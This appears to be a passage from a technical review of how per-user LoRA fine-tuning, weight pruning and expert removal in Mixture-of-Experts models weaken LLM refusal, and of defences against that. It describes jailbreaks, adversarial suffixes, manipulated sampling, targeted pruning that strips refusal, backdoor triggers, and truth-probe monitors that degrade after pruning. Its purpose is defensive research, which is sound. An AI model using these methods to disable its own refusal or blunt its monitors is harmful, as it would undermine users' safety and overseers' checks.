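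It is also unclear how much of the protection comes from routing itself. The LoRA adapters in these experiments changed only the attention weights, so routing drifted only because the routers received different vectors. The penalty may have pulled those vectors back toward their original values along with the routing, which could preserve refusal even if the choice of experts mattered little.

Kim and colleagues didn't measure how often a model with SafeMoE refuses harmless questions, but Liang and colleagues did when they tested it as a defence against jailbreaks, which it wasn't designed to stop. Qwen3-30B-A3B's refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding questions rose from 5% to 23%, while its share of safe responses to the three kinds of jailbreak rose only from 4–9% to 8–13%. Keeping the routing close to the aligned model's evidently doesn't help much against prompts that already jailbreak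 the aligned model.

### Strengthening refusal before users' data arrives

A developer can also try to make refusal sturdier before anyone adapts the model, which would be convenient if many users are going to train adapters on it. RASA, the method that Liang and colleagues propose, alternates between retraining the experts that successful jailbreaks use most and adjusting the routers. To choose the experts, it pairs each successful jailbreak prompt with the plain version of the same request, which the model refuses, and scores every expert by

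Δ = share of jailbreak prompts that activate it − share of plain requests that activate it

An expert that is active on 30% of the jailbreak prompts and 12% of the plain requests scores 0.18. RASA retrains the 10% to 15% of experts with the highest scores and adjusts the routers with a KL penalty like SafeMoE's.

After RASA training on all three kinds of jailbreak, OLMoE gave safe responses to between 98% and 100% of the prompts, Qwen3-30B-A3B to all of them, and Mixtral-8x7B to at least 97%. The training also led to more refusals of harmless questions. The refusal rate rose from 17% to 24% in OLMoE and from 5% to 24% in Qwen3, but training all the weights to refuse raised it to at least 50% in every test. RASA was weaker against an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation. Even with an extended version of the method, models gave safe responses only 45% to 55% of the time.

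Restoring OLMoE's original routing after RASA only lowered the share of safe responses from 100% to 94–96%. Liang and colleagues take this as evidence that RASA repairs the experts instead of bypassing them. But RASA changes the routing very little, so restoring it was bound to have less effect than restoring it after full safety training.

In another test, restoring the selected experts' original weights reduced the share of safe responses from 100% to 31%, while restoring randomly chosen experts left it at 92%. This shows that the improvement lies in the selected experts, but it does not show that those experts caused the original weakness. RASA had never retrained most of OLMoE's experts, so restoring random ones often changed nothing. Training randomly chosen experts to refuse also worked against the jailbreak used in training, but it increased refusals of harmless questions by 22 to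 72 percentage points more than RASA did.

Liang and colleagues didn't fine-tune the models on new data after applying RASA, so training an adapter on a user's data might undo the protection. This is a particular concern for OLMoE, because at least 86% of the experts that RASA retrained were in the first four of its 16 layers, while the drift that Kim and colleagues measured in that model was largest in the upper layers.

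*SEAL* (2026) instead strengthens the shared experts by training LoRA adapters on them, leaving the routers and routed experts unchanged. (An older method by Shen and colleagues, also called SEAL, selects training data.) A change in routing can't bypass a shared expert, but a later adapter can still weaken the expert's effect by changing its weights or its input vector x.

*SEAL* reports consistent safety gains in four models with 14 to 35 billion weights, with little loss of usefulness. The tests covered malicious fine-tuning, prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model reads) and pruning of individual neurons. These tests make SEAL more relevant than RASA to a model that users will later train, although malicious fine-tuning isn't the same as training on an honest person's messages. SEAL can't help models without shared experts, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, OLMoE or GPT-OSS-20B.

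### Choices when training an adapter for each user

Freezing the router is a sensible default because it removes one source of routing drift and leaves less to store for each user, although the SafeMoE experiments show that routing can still drift. None of these studies compared frozen and trainable routers on the same user data, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Adding SafeMoE's penalty is better supported, at least where users might include harmful examples.

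Limiting how much of the model the adapter can change offers little protection by itself. When the training data included harmful examples, an adapter with 0.015% as many weights as OLMoE raised the model's harmful compliance to 62%, and training all the weights raised it to 58%. An operator could still reasonably avoid adapting the experts that SAFEx or a similar method links to refusal, but the available experiments don't show that adapting only the other experts preserves refusal better.

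A less demanding precaution is to mix examples of refusal into the user's data, provided somebody checks them first. Zhang and colleagues added 1% safety examples to each task's data. When they drew these at random from BeaverTails, a public collection for safety research, Llama 3's average harmful compliance rose from 20.2% to 59.2%. They attribute the increase to noisy examples. BeaverTails does contain harmful answers, since Kim and colleagues took their 500 from it. Random examples from another collection, Aegis, reduced the rate to 7.5%.

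DataRx chooses the examples that the model most needs. It first averages the model's internal vectors for 100 refusals and for 100 harmful answers, which gives two reference points in each layer, R and C. It then scores a request and its answer by

S = average over layers of [cos(h, R) − cos(h, C)]

where h is the model's vector at the end of the answer and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The value of a training example is S for the refusal it contains minus S for the model's own answer to the same request. A request that the model already refuses adds little, while one that it answers is worth including.

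With this selection, Llama 3's rate was 13.7% using BeaverTails and 4.3% using Aegis. But DataRx considers only examples that contain refusals, which removes the harmful answers before scoring. A simpler method that also kept only refusals, and balanced them by type of harm, reached 27.9% and 6.0%. The scoring therefore helped a lot with BeaverTails, the poorer collection, but only slightly with Aegis. Safer models generally also refused more harmless questions.

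The operator could choose the examples once for the base model and reuse them for every user, because the selection depends on the base model's answers, not the user's data. For MoE models, the evidence comes mainly from SafeInstr, which helped Qwen1.5-MoE considerably and OLMoE much less.

Filtering a user's data is harder to justify when there is little of it. For example, removing the riskiest fifth of 300 messages leaves 240. The risk scores are practical, though, because an operator can compute them on a small model. Scores from Qwen3-8B still separated risky from safe examples for Qwen3-32B, whose harmful compliance ranged from 28.9% for the riskiest level to 2.0% for the safest. However, each training run used only one risk level, which is different from removing the riskiest examples from a mixture.

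Filtering by token preserves more of the text but could remove some of what makes it personal. TOSS's useful reference model is trained on general instructions, so it may assign a lower probability to a user's slang or swearing than the harmful model does. Those tokens would then get high harm scores even though the user meant no harm. The operator would also have to train a deliberately harmful model and keep it secure.

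Lowering the learning rate requires no extra data or models, but it may make the adapter less accurate. It also may not preserve refusals well enough. Mistral-7B, which already refused poorly, lost a substantial part of its refusal behavior even at the lower rate that Zhang and colleagues tested. For an honest user's adapter, a low learning rate, a frozen router and a small set of checked refusals are a reasonable starting point, with SafeMoE's penalty added if the model has experts and the operator has the time.

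The time added by the penalty matters more for adapters trained on little data. On OLMoE, the penalty added 17 seconds to an 809-second run with 5,500 training examples. The added time depends on the number of harmful requests, not on the amount of user data. Ordinary training for a user with 300 messages would take only about 44 seconds, so the same 17 seconds would add almost 40%. For 10,000 users, the penalty would add about 48 hours on one GPU.

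It is unknown whether any of these defences works reliably across thousands of separate adapters. The experiments on SafeMoE, TOSS, DataRx and Wang and colleagues' risk scores all used public datasets, not individual people's messages. An average over many adapters could also hide failures in a few of them. If 9,900 adapters answer 2% of harmful requests and 100 answer 70%, the average is 2.7%.

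## Pruning weights with a user's data

Training an adapter doesn't make a model smaller, so someone who wants to run it on an ordinary computer may also need to prune it. Some pruning algorithms use only the weights, while others also use sample text, which could be the user's own. The experiments on refusal, bias and truthfulness used public text and dense models, so any conclusion about pruning with one person's messages, or about the experts in a Mixture-of-Experts model, is an inference from those experiments.

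### How the algorithms choose

Each output of a layer is a sum of the layer's inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Magnitude pruning scores each weight w by |w| alone, so it deletes the same weights for every user. Wanda's score, |w| · ‖x‖, also depends on the weight's input x in the calibration data. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the input's squared values over all tokens. Setting w to zero changes the output by wx at each token, so the squared changes add up to w²‖x‖², the square of the score. Wanda therefore deletes the weights whose removal, one at a time, would change the output least on the calibration data.

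For example, a row might have the weights 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The norms of their inputs might be 1, 1, 3 and 2 on general text, and 1, 4, 0.5 and 2 on one user's text.

| Weight | Score on general text | Score on the user's text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

When Wanda prunes half the row, it keeps the first and third weights if it uses the general text, and the first and second if it uses the user's text. Magnitude pruning keeps the first and second weights regardless of the text.

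SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights, and tries to delete those whose removal would change the output least after the adjustment. Suppose two inputs always have equal values in a user's messages, and their weights are 0.5 and 0.4. SparseGPT can delete the 0.4 and raise the 0.5 to 0.9 without changing the output on those messages. But if some other text sets the first input to 0 and the second to 1, the output is 0 instead of 0.4. Fitting the model closely to the calibration data helps if the data are representative, but could do harm if they aren't.

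### Why a user's text might cost the model its refusals

Suppose an input has the value 5 at refusal tokens and 0 everywhere else. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, 100 of them from refusals, its norm is 50, half that of an input that is always 1. In a sample without refusals, its norm is 0, so Wanda deletes its weight, however large. Most people's messages contain few harmful requests, so pruning with those messages could delete weights that the model needs for refusing. This is an inference, since none of the experiments below used one person's messages for calibration.

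Real inputs are rarely so specialized. Refusing a request depends on first processing its meaning, and ordinary text uses the weights needed for that. General calibration text may also contain few refusals. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual set as 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4, a collection of web pages. A user's sample would be narrower and much smaller. For example, 300 messages of 30 tokens each contain 9,000 tokens in total, about 3% as many as the usual set.

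In an MoE model, the router divides these tokens among the experts. If each token goes to 8 of 128 experts, 9,000 tokens give each expert about 560 on average, and some may get none. If an expert gets no tokens, its inputs all have a norm of 0, so its weights all score 0 and Wanda prunes them arbitrarily. To prevent this, an operator can count the tokens that reach each expert during calibration and use general text to score the weights of any expert that received too few.

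### How much refusal pruning removes

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in Llama-2-7B-chat that matter for refusing but not for ordinary tasks. They scored each weight's importance on harmful requests paired with refusals and on general instructions, then removed the weights important only for the refusals. With less than 3% of its weights removed, the model complied with close to 100% of harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six standard tests fell from 0.58 but stayed above 0.50. Random guessing would score about 0.38 on these tests, so the model may have lost up to two fifths of its advantage over guessing, though Wei and colleagues consider the drop in accuracy mild.

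They removed these weights deliberately. Pruning on text without refusals doesn't target them, but it doesn't specially protect them either. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, came closest to measuring the result. They used Wanda to delete half the weights of two chat models, calibrating on either general instructions without safety-related examples or harmful requests with refusals.

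The table shows harmful compliance rates on 100 other requests. An adversarial suffix is a string of odd text that an algorithm has optimized to prevent refusal. In the last column, the attacker changed how the software picks each token and left out the model's usual chat format.

| Model and pruning | Plain requests | Adversarial suffix | Manipulated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, not pruned | 16% | 9% | 27% |
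| Wanda, refusals | 17% | 13% | 26% |
| Wanda, general instructions | 17% | 24% | 32% |
| Magnitude | 60% | 35% | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B, not pruned | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Wanda, refusals | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| Wanda, general instructions | 4% | 13% | 12% |

Llama-2 and Llama-3 both became much easier to attack with a suffix when pruned with general instructions as calibration data. Calibrating on refusals instead prevented about three quarters of this increase in vulnerability. Compared with general instructions, it lowered average accuracy on five standard tests only slightly, by 1.7 points in Llama-2 and less than a point in Llama-3.

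The benefit could be smaller in practice, because the calibration requests came from the same public collection as the test requests. The scoring was also crude, because it counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful. The 60% for magnitude pruning could therefore include some nonsense answers.

Wei and colleagues provide some further support. When they deleted the weights with the lowest importance scores on refusals, Llama-2 became slightly more resistant to manipulated sampling, although results against adversarial suffixes varied. Calibrating on refusals is a reasonable precaution if nobody has tampered with the model, but with Wanda it hardly helped against deliberately planted behaviour.

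Chhabra and Khalili attribute the loss of refusal to a shift in the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified. The direction's similarity to the original (where 1 means identical) was at least 0.99 after quantization but between 0.35 and 0.90 after Wanda, which fits the finding that quantization harms refusal less. However, their comparison of calibration sets doesn't fit this explanation. Models calibrated on refusals resisted attacks better than models calibrated on general instructions, even though their refusal direction moved further (to 0.35 instead of 0.54 in Llama-2, and to 0.73 instead of 0.90 in Llama-3).

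The damage also varies between models. When Egashira and colleagues used Wanda to remove half the weights from untampered models, Qwen2.5-7B lost far more of its refusal behavior than OLMo-2-7B.

### When pruning made a model refuse more

*Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024) found that moderate pruning can make a model harder to jailbreak. The study tested three models, each with 7 billion weights, after using the Wanda method to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of those weights. The test prompts combined 225 harmful tasks with ten jailbreak prompts, such as role-playing scenarios. Llama-2's refusal rates rose by an average of 8.5%, with the best result at 20% pruning. At 30%, it refused less often than before pruning. Vicuna improved somewhat, and Mistral, which refused least to begin with, didn't improve.

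Much of the disagreement comes from what each study pruned. Hasan and colleagues pruned only attention weights, which make up about a third of Llama-2-7B. Pruning 20% of them removes roughly 6% of the model, whereas Chhabra and Khalili removed 50%. Pruning attention may also be safer, because *Localizing Safety Alignment* located most of the refusal behaviour in the feed-forward blocks, which attention pruning leaves untouched. Llama-2 resisted jailbreaks less well when Hasan and colleagues pruned those blocks or all layers than when they pruned attention alone.

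The type of test matters too. Hasan and colleagues suggest that pruning helps keep the model's attention on a harmful request rather than on the story around it. In their measurements, the share of attention from the request's tokens that went to other tokens of the same request also peaked at 20% pruning. The explanation is plausible but rests on a correlation. It also concerns long, elaborate jailbreaks, so it gives little reason to expect more refusals of plain requests.

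Hasan and colleagues' other tests provide weak support. They put harmful requests from AdvBench into the same ten jailbreaks, and Llama-2 failed to refuse 21 of the 5,720 prompts before pruning, 14 after 20% pruning and 25 after 30%. An automated suffix attack, tested on ten requests, succeeded on four before pruning, five after 10% pruning, four after 20%, none after 30% and four after 40%. The researchers consider the zero at 30% statistically significant, but it is one of four comparisons, each on only ten requests, and the benefit disappeared at 40%.

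Together, the studies suggest that pruning a few attention weights can make a model with good safety training slightly more resistant to some jailbreaks, but deleting half of all the weights usually weakens refusal. Pruning is therefore a poor way for an operator to try to make a model safer.

### Bias and toxic text

A model can keep refusing harmful requests and still treat people less fairly. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) used four algorithms to prune Llama-2 and Tülu-2 (a version of Llama-2 trained to follow instructions) by 10% to 60%. They compared the results with three kinds of quantization.

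Toxicity scores fell with more pruning because the models produced broken English, which the automatic judges rated as harmless, so the lower scores don't indicate an improvement. After heavy magnitude pruning, toxicity dropped close to zero because the output was no longer language.

Questions with fixed answers don't have this problem. One of the tests, BBQ, asks about people from different social groups and allows answers that follow a stereotype, contradict it or avoid choosing. Where the text does settle the answer, the bias score is

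bias = r / (r + a)

where r is the number of answers that follow the stereotype and a is the number that contradict it. If 30 answers follow it and 20 contradict it, the score is 0.6. As pruning increased, accuracy on these questions fell sharply and bias rose.

Pruning another 10% of the weights could also change the bias against one group considerably while the average across groups stayed about the same. If an operator serves a particular group, measuring bias against that group separately is therefore worthwhile.

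Llama-2-13B predicted African American English less well than standard English, and pruning worsened its predictions for both without narrowing the gap. Even with half its weights deleted, the model predicted standard English better than the unpruned model predicted African American English. Calibrating on messages in a user's dialect might preserve more of the model's ability to predict it, but Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

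### Truthfulness and the internal signs of a lie

Pruning can also blur the internal signals researchers use to check whether a model is telling the truth. Fu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in. They recorded the vector in one middle layer at the end of each statement and trained a small classifier to tell the true statements from the false ones. They then tested the classifier on a topic left out of training to see whether it generalized.

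Fu and colleagues found that after the pruning method Wanda deleted half of a model's weights, the accuracy of a simple classifier fell from 90.1% to 77.8%. The accuracy of TTPD, a classifier designed to handle statements containing "not", fell from 93.2% to 85.6%. They trained their classifiers on vectors from the pruned model, so a classifier trained before pruning might do even worse afterwards. An operator who monitors a model with such a classifier should therefore measure its accuracy again after pruning.

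Lost knowledge and a weaker sign of truth would both reduce the classifier's accuracy, and this test can't separate them. For example, if pruning has removed the fact that a city is in France, the vector can't show whether a statement that places it there is true. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model lies more.

### Choosing how much to prune in each layer

Wanda normally deletes the same share of weights in every layer. Fu and colleagues first tried keeping more weights in the layers that best separate true statements from false ones. They measured separation by comparing the variance between the two groups of vectors with the variance within each group. This method, SWL, made the classifiers slightly less accurate, probably because it removed too many important weights from the early layers.

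Another method, OWL, keeps more weights in layers with many outliers, which are weights whose Wanda scores are many times their layer's average. Fu and colleagues combined SWL and OWL in TPLO. It starts with the share of weights that SWL would keep in each layer, replaces the shares for the early layers with OWL's, and then shifts all the shares by the same amount so that their average meets the target.

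Suppose a model has four layers and the target is to keep 50% of the weights. SWL would keep 44%, 48%, 56% and 52%, and OWL would keep 52% and 50% in the first two layers. Replacing SWL's first two values with OWL's gives 52%, 50%, 56% and 52%, which averages 52.5%. Subtracting 2.5 points from each brings the average back to 50%, with the layers keeping 49.5%, 47.5%, 53.5% and 49.5%.

The table shows how accurately the classifiers detected false statements at 50% pruning, with C4 as the calibration data.

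| Pruning method | Simple classifier | TTPD |
|---|---|---|
| Not pruned | 90.1% | 93.2% |
| Wanda, same share in each layer | 77.8% | 85.6% |
| SWL | 77.5% | 84.4% |
| OWL | 79.9% | 87.8% |
| TPLO | 80.8% | 87.9% |

TPLO recovered about a quarter of the loss with the simple classifier and three tenths with TTPD. Most of the gain over Wanda came from OWL alone, and TPLO's further improvement was smaller than the variation between runs. Fu and colleagues also replaced half the calibration passages with text about common misconceptions, which GPT-4o had expanded from a test of truthfulness. This raised TPLO's accuracy with TTPD to 88.7% but lowered it slightly with the simple classifier. Calibration data on the right subject evidently don't guarantee that pruning will preserve the behaviour.

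Fu and colleagues tested only truthfulness, but an operator could adapt the idea to refusal by measuring how well each layer separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Preserving or repairing refusal

*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) applies a related idea to refusal. Dynamic pruning chooses which parts of the model to skip for each request. The paper's method, AAPP, protects the parts that matter for safe behaviour. With AAPP at 30% pruning, Llama-2-7B-Chat accepted 21.6% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 35.3% under an existing dynamic method. Since the choice of what to skip depends on the current request, a user's old messages would have less influence over it.

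After ordinary pruning, a developer can try to restore refusal directly. Chhabra and Khalili do this with a small change to one layer:

W ← W + α · r · rᵀ · W

Here r is the original model's refusal direction, and rᵀW gives the component of the layer's output along r. The change amplifies this component by an amount that depends on α. In the models calibrated on general instructions, it reduced compliance under the suffix attack from 24% to about 14% in Llama-2 (a 41% relative reduction) and from 13% to about 11% in Llama-3 (a 17% relative reduction).

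Accuracy on standard tests barely changed, but Chhabra and Khalili didn't count refusals of harmless questions, which could rise when a developer amplifies refusal. The repair also fills in zeros that pruning created in that layer. Chhabra and Khalili say it is unclear whether their findings extend to MoE models.

A developer can instead make refusal more robust before anyone prunes the model. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) fine-tune a model to prefer safe answers while gradually removing the neurons most important for refusal, so the rest of the network has to learn to refuse. In tests on four models, this reduced the success rate of some attacks by up to 90% and made the models much more resistant to attacks that delete neurons. If refusal depends less on a few neurons, ordinary pruning, which is milder than the attacks tested, should also damage it less.

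### Pruning as a defence

Pruning can also remove unwanted behaviour if the algorithm targets the right weights. After fine-tuning, *Antidote* (2024) looks for the weights responsible for harmful answers and deletes them in a single step. Defences that act before or during fine-tuning can fail when the learning rate is high or the training is long. Antidote doesn't depend on how the harmful weights arose, so it should be less sensitive to training settings.

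How well pruning works depends on how accurately it finds the weights that produce harmful answers, and its results were uneven in Kim and colleagues' tests on MoE models. Training an adapter on an honest user's data may also weaken the weights that support refusal without creating any that specifically produce harmful answers. In that case, deleting more weights wouldn't restore the refusals.

Results against backdoors are also modest. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) compared several methods on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The backdoor made the classifier mislabel reviews with a particular sentence structure. After ordinary fine-tuning, it still mislabeled 41.7% of these reviews. The most effective pruning method, which used gradients (how strongly each weight affects the training loss) to choose what to delete, reduced this to 31.7%.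 Accuracy on normal reviews stayed at about 92%. When the trigger was a style of writing, the best method left 28.1% mislabeled. The experiment didn't involve a chatbot or refusals.

Untargeted pruning can destroy useful abilities. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that a general pruning defence reduced Llama-3.1-8B's average score on programming problems from 49.0% to 2.2%. A targeted method that tries to isolate the neurons responsible for the backdoor kept the score at 47.6%.

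### Choosing how to prune

Before pruning half of a model's weights, an operator should consider quantization, which also halves the model's size by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the 8-bit Tülu-2-13B scored 55.6% on truthfulness and 56.7% on general knowledge, while a version with half its weights deleted scored 44.4% and 51.3%. If the model still has to be pruned by half, the evidence favours Wanda over magnitude pruning. For light pruning, magnitude pruning is a reasonable choice, because an operator can test one pruned model and use it for everyone.

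Pruning 20% of all weights is a sensible starting point, as long as refusal is tested again before each increase. Xu and colleagues found that pruned models began to behave quite differently from the originals at about 40%. *Pruning for Protection* reports good results at 20% and 30%, but those percentages apply only to attention weights, so they don't justify pruning the whole model by that much.

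Calibrating on a mixture of general text, refusals and the user's messages seems better than calibrating on the messages alone, though none of these studies tested that mixture. Refusals need to make up a substantial share of it. In the earlier example, refusals made up 1% of the tokens, so an input with the value 5 on refusals had half the norm of an input that was always 1. If refusals made up 20% of the tokens, the first input's norm would be 2.2 times the second's.

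Pruning with a mixture of two sets of text can delete weights that pruning with either set alone would keep, so testing the sets separately isn't enough. Suppose the norms in the example row came from equal amounts of text, and the operator now combines three parts of general text with one part of the user's. Averaging the squared norms in those proportions gives scores of about 0.90, 1.09, 1.04 and 0.40. Wanda would keep the second and third weights and delete the first, which it would have kept using either set alone.

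The last choice is whether to fine-tune before or after pruning. Xu and colleagues tried both orders on Llama-2-7B, deleting half the weights and training the model on general instructions. Pruning first gave better results for following instructions and for general knowledge with every algorithm they tried. With Wanda, for instance, the model scored 5.25 out of 10 on a test of conversation when pruned first and 3.86 when pruned last, compared with 5.93 for the unpruned model. Pruning first lets the remaining weights adjust to the deletions during training. Truthfulness was better with pruning first in four of eight comparisons and worse in the other four.

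These tests didn't measure refusal. Fine-tuning can also undo a careful choice of calibration data. Wei and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 100 harmless examples while freezing 67% of its weights, starting with those most important for refusal. The model then answered 89% of harmful requests, compared with 94% when they froze nothing. Preserving these weights during pruning therefore won't protect refusal during later training, and the operator still needs to add checked refusals to the user's data.

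For a service with many users, it makes sense to prune the base model once, using general text and refusals, and then train a separate adapter for each person. The server should keep the adapters separate from the base model's weights, because adding an adapter's update BA to a pruned weight matrix would fill in its zeros. Each user's messages then affect only that person's adapter, which the operator can remove. If the operator had also used the messages to choose which weights to delete, reversing their effect would require a copy of the unpruned model.

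## Removing experts or running fewer of them

Deleting whole experts leaves an ordinary MoE model that the usual serving software can load without changes. The main reason to do this is to save memory. At 57 GiB, Qwen3-30B-A3B is too large for most home computers. On a server, the experts also leave less memory for the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every conversation in progress (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026, *Prune, Don't Merge*). Someone who uses a model only for email and code may rarely need some of its experts, so those are the natural ones to delete.

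Most of the direct evidence on refusal, however, concerns expert reduction, which speeds up a model without saving memory.

### How REAP and RAZOR score experts

The simplest method counts how often the router selects each expert on the calibration data and deletes the least used. REAP, the method that Lasby and colleagues proposed, scores an expert by

S = average of g · ‖f‖ over the tokens sent to it

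where g is the weight that the router gives the expert and ‖f‖ is the length of the expert's output vector. REAP then deletes the lowest-scoring experts in each layer.

Suppose expert X processes 1% of the tokens, with an average g · ‖f‖ of 3.0, and expert Y processes 20%, with an average of 0.5. Pruning by token count would delete X, while REAP would delete Y.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, fitted the common scores into one formula:

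S = (1/Nᵇ) · Σ gᵅ · ‖f‖ᵝ

Here N is the number of tokens sent to the expert, and the sum is over those tokens. Setting all three exponents to 0 gives the simple count, and setting them all to 1 gives REAP. Liu and colleagues calibrated each score separately on web text, code and mathematics, then compared how well the resulting lists of experts to delete agreed. Dividing by N (b = 1) increased the agreement most, and leaving out the router's weight (α = 0) increased it further.

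Liu and colleagues therefore recommend scoring experts by an average that leaves out router weights if the model must stay good at everything. Scores that include frequency of use and router weights can work better if only one task matters. Pruning for one person seems similar to pruning for one task, but the model must still be able to refuse requests, even though the person's messages rarely call for it. A score that ignores frequency therefore seems safer, although Liu and colleagues didn't test refusal.

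REAP's score also leaves out what happens after the deletion, when the router sends the token to a replacement. Song and Zheng (2026), in *RAZOR*, include the replacement. For each token, they compute the change that deleting one expert would cause:

damage = ‖w(f − c) − w′(f′ − c)‖ / (1 − w + w′)

Here c is the layer's original mixture of expert outputs, w and f are the deleted expert's weight and output, and w′ and f′ are the replacement's. The original weights sum to one, and w′ is on the same scale.

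In the four-expert layer with k = 2, A and B have rescaled weights of 0.57 and 0.43 and outputs of 2.0 and −1.0, so the layer produces 0.71. Suppose C outputs 1.0. B looks less important than A for this token because its contribution is smaller in size, 0.43 against 1.14. But if B is deleted, the layer uses A and C and produces 1.67, a change of 0.95. If A is deleted, the layer uses B and C and produces −0.20, a change of 0.91. Deleting B changes the output slightly more because B's negative output was balancing A's.

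RAZOR takes the root mean square of the damage over all tokens sent to the expert, which gives extra weight to occasional large changes. The table shows average scores on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and following instructions.

| Model | Not pruned | REAP, 25% deleted | RAZOR, 25% deleted | REAP, 50% deleted | RAZOR, 50% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 44.8 | 42.4 | 44.5 | 34.5 | 40.1 |
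| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 61.6 | 59.8 | 62.1 | 55.7 | 58.7 |

The formula is exact only for a single deletion with everything else unchanged. When pruning deletes half the experts, it may delete the replacement too. Song and Zheng found that RAZOR's choice of experts in Qwen3.6 was less stable than REAP's when they varied the calibration budget. That could be a drawback for a user with only a few hundred messages.

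### What permanent removal costs

Rasymas and Kvedaras pruned Qwen3-30B-A3B for five tasks at Hostinger, a web-hosting company. They calibrated on 5,666 of its production conversations, which are close to a user's own data, and tested on 2,000 other examples per task. After they deleted a quarter of the experts with REAP, the model sorted products and detected design requests about as well as before, but the share of acceptable marketing descriptions for domain names fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. With half the experts deleted, it fell to 71.3%. Scores for email templates hardly changed with a quarter deleted but dropped from 70.2 to 45.2 with half deleted.

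Most of the email losses came from broken formatting or text that never ended. Most of the failed non-English domain descriptions began with an English phrase copied from the prompt. At least 68% of the calibration text was English. So pruning can damage a task even when the calibration data include it.

Merging experts worked less well than pruning them. When the number of experts was cut by a quarter, the merged model kept 62.5% of the original's quality on the two writing tasks, compared with 93.6% for the model pruned with REAP. Lasby and colleagues' analysis suggests that merging does worse because it fixes the proportions in which the old experts are combined, whereas after pruning the router can still weight each surviving expert separately.

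None of this measures refusal. Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026), who examine pruning for biomedicine in *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*, point out that earlier studies mainly evaluated usefulness on benchmarks.

Szentmiklossy, Lasby and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression*, studied safety directly, compressing Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B with different proportions of safety data. The effects of deleting or merging experts depended heavily on that proportion, and one merging method gave the least stable results. Quantization was generally more stable, though it also changed behaviour. Some heavily pruned models looked steadier on certain fairness benchmarks, but their answers to the same prompts had moved further from the original model's. An improved benchmark score after pruning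 is therefore poor evidence that the model still behaves as it did before.

Song and Zheng compared the pruned and original models' predictions on safety-related text, and they warn that agreement there doesn't establish safety either. Their measure, a KL divergence like the one used for routing drift, compares how the two models predict each next token of the same reference text. A pruned model can agree with the original on every word that follows "I can't" even if it would no longer begin its own reply that way. If the divergence is 2.0 at the first token of a 200-token refusal and 0.01 at each of the others, the average is only about 0.02. And if the original model complied with harmful requests, agreement with it isn't evidence that the pruned model is safe.

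In the SAFEx experiments, switching off 12 particular experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its refusal rate by 22 points, which is another reason for caution. Deleting a random half of the experts would remove six of those 12 on average. REAP and RAZOR don't delete at random, but little in their selection criteria would protect these experts if the calibration data contain no refusals.

### How running fewer experts weakens refusal

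Potraghloo and colleagues tested expert reduction on nine MoE models with 472 harmful requests, comparing each model with its unmodified version on the same prompts. They presented every request in three forms: on its own, with a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse, and with a jailbreak that dictates the answer's opening words. Their main setting kept two thirds of the selected experts, rounded up.

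The table covers the seven models in the main analysis. It gives each original harmful compliance rate, followed by the change in percentage points.

| Model | Experts per token | Rescales weights | Plain request | Told not to refuse | Opening dictated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 → 3 | No | 7.6%, 0.0 | 46.6%, +18.4 | 79.9%, +6.8 |
| OLMoE | 8 → 6 | No | 3.4%, −0.6 | 24.2%, +9.5 | 30.9%, +5.3 |
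| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 → 4 | No | 12.3%, +3.4 | 43.6%, +6.6 | 45.3%, −2.3 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 6 → 4 | Yes | 8.7%, +0.8 | 41.7%, +0.8 | 58.5%, +6.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 → 3 | Yes | 1.7%, −0.6 | 6.6%, −0.6 | 0.2%, 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 → 6 | Yes | 1.3%, 0.0 | 10.0%, −4.2 | 5.5%, −3.6 |
| Moonlight-16B | 6 → 4 | Yes | 37.3%, −4.9 | 86.9%, −5.3 | 91.7%, −0.6 |

Rerunning the original models with the prompts in a different order changed the rates by up to 2.75 points, so the smallest differences are weak evidence of a real change. The three large increases under the instruction not to refuse were statistically significant. The evidence for DeepSeek-V2-Lite is weaker, because human annotators found a rise of only 2.5 points in clearly harmful answers, which could be due to chance. The rise was 4.7 points when they also counted partial answers.

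An operator who checked only accuracy would have noticed little, because scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by no more than 1.8 points. A general loss of ability does not explain the result. A 4-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy than the version running three experts, yet the share of harmful requests it answered was 8.5 points lower than the original model's.

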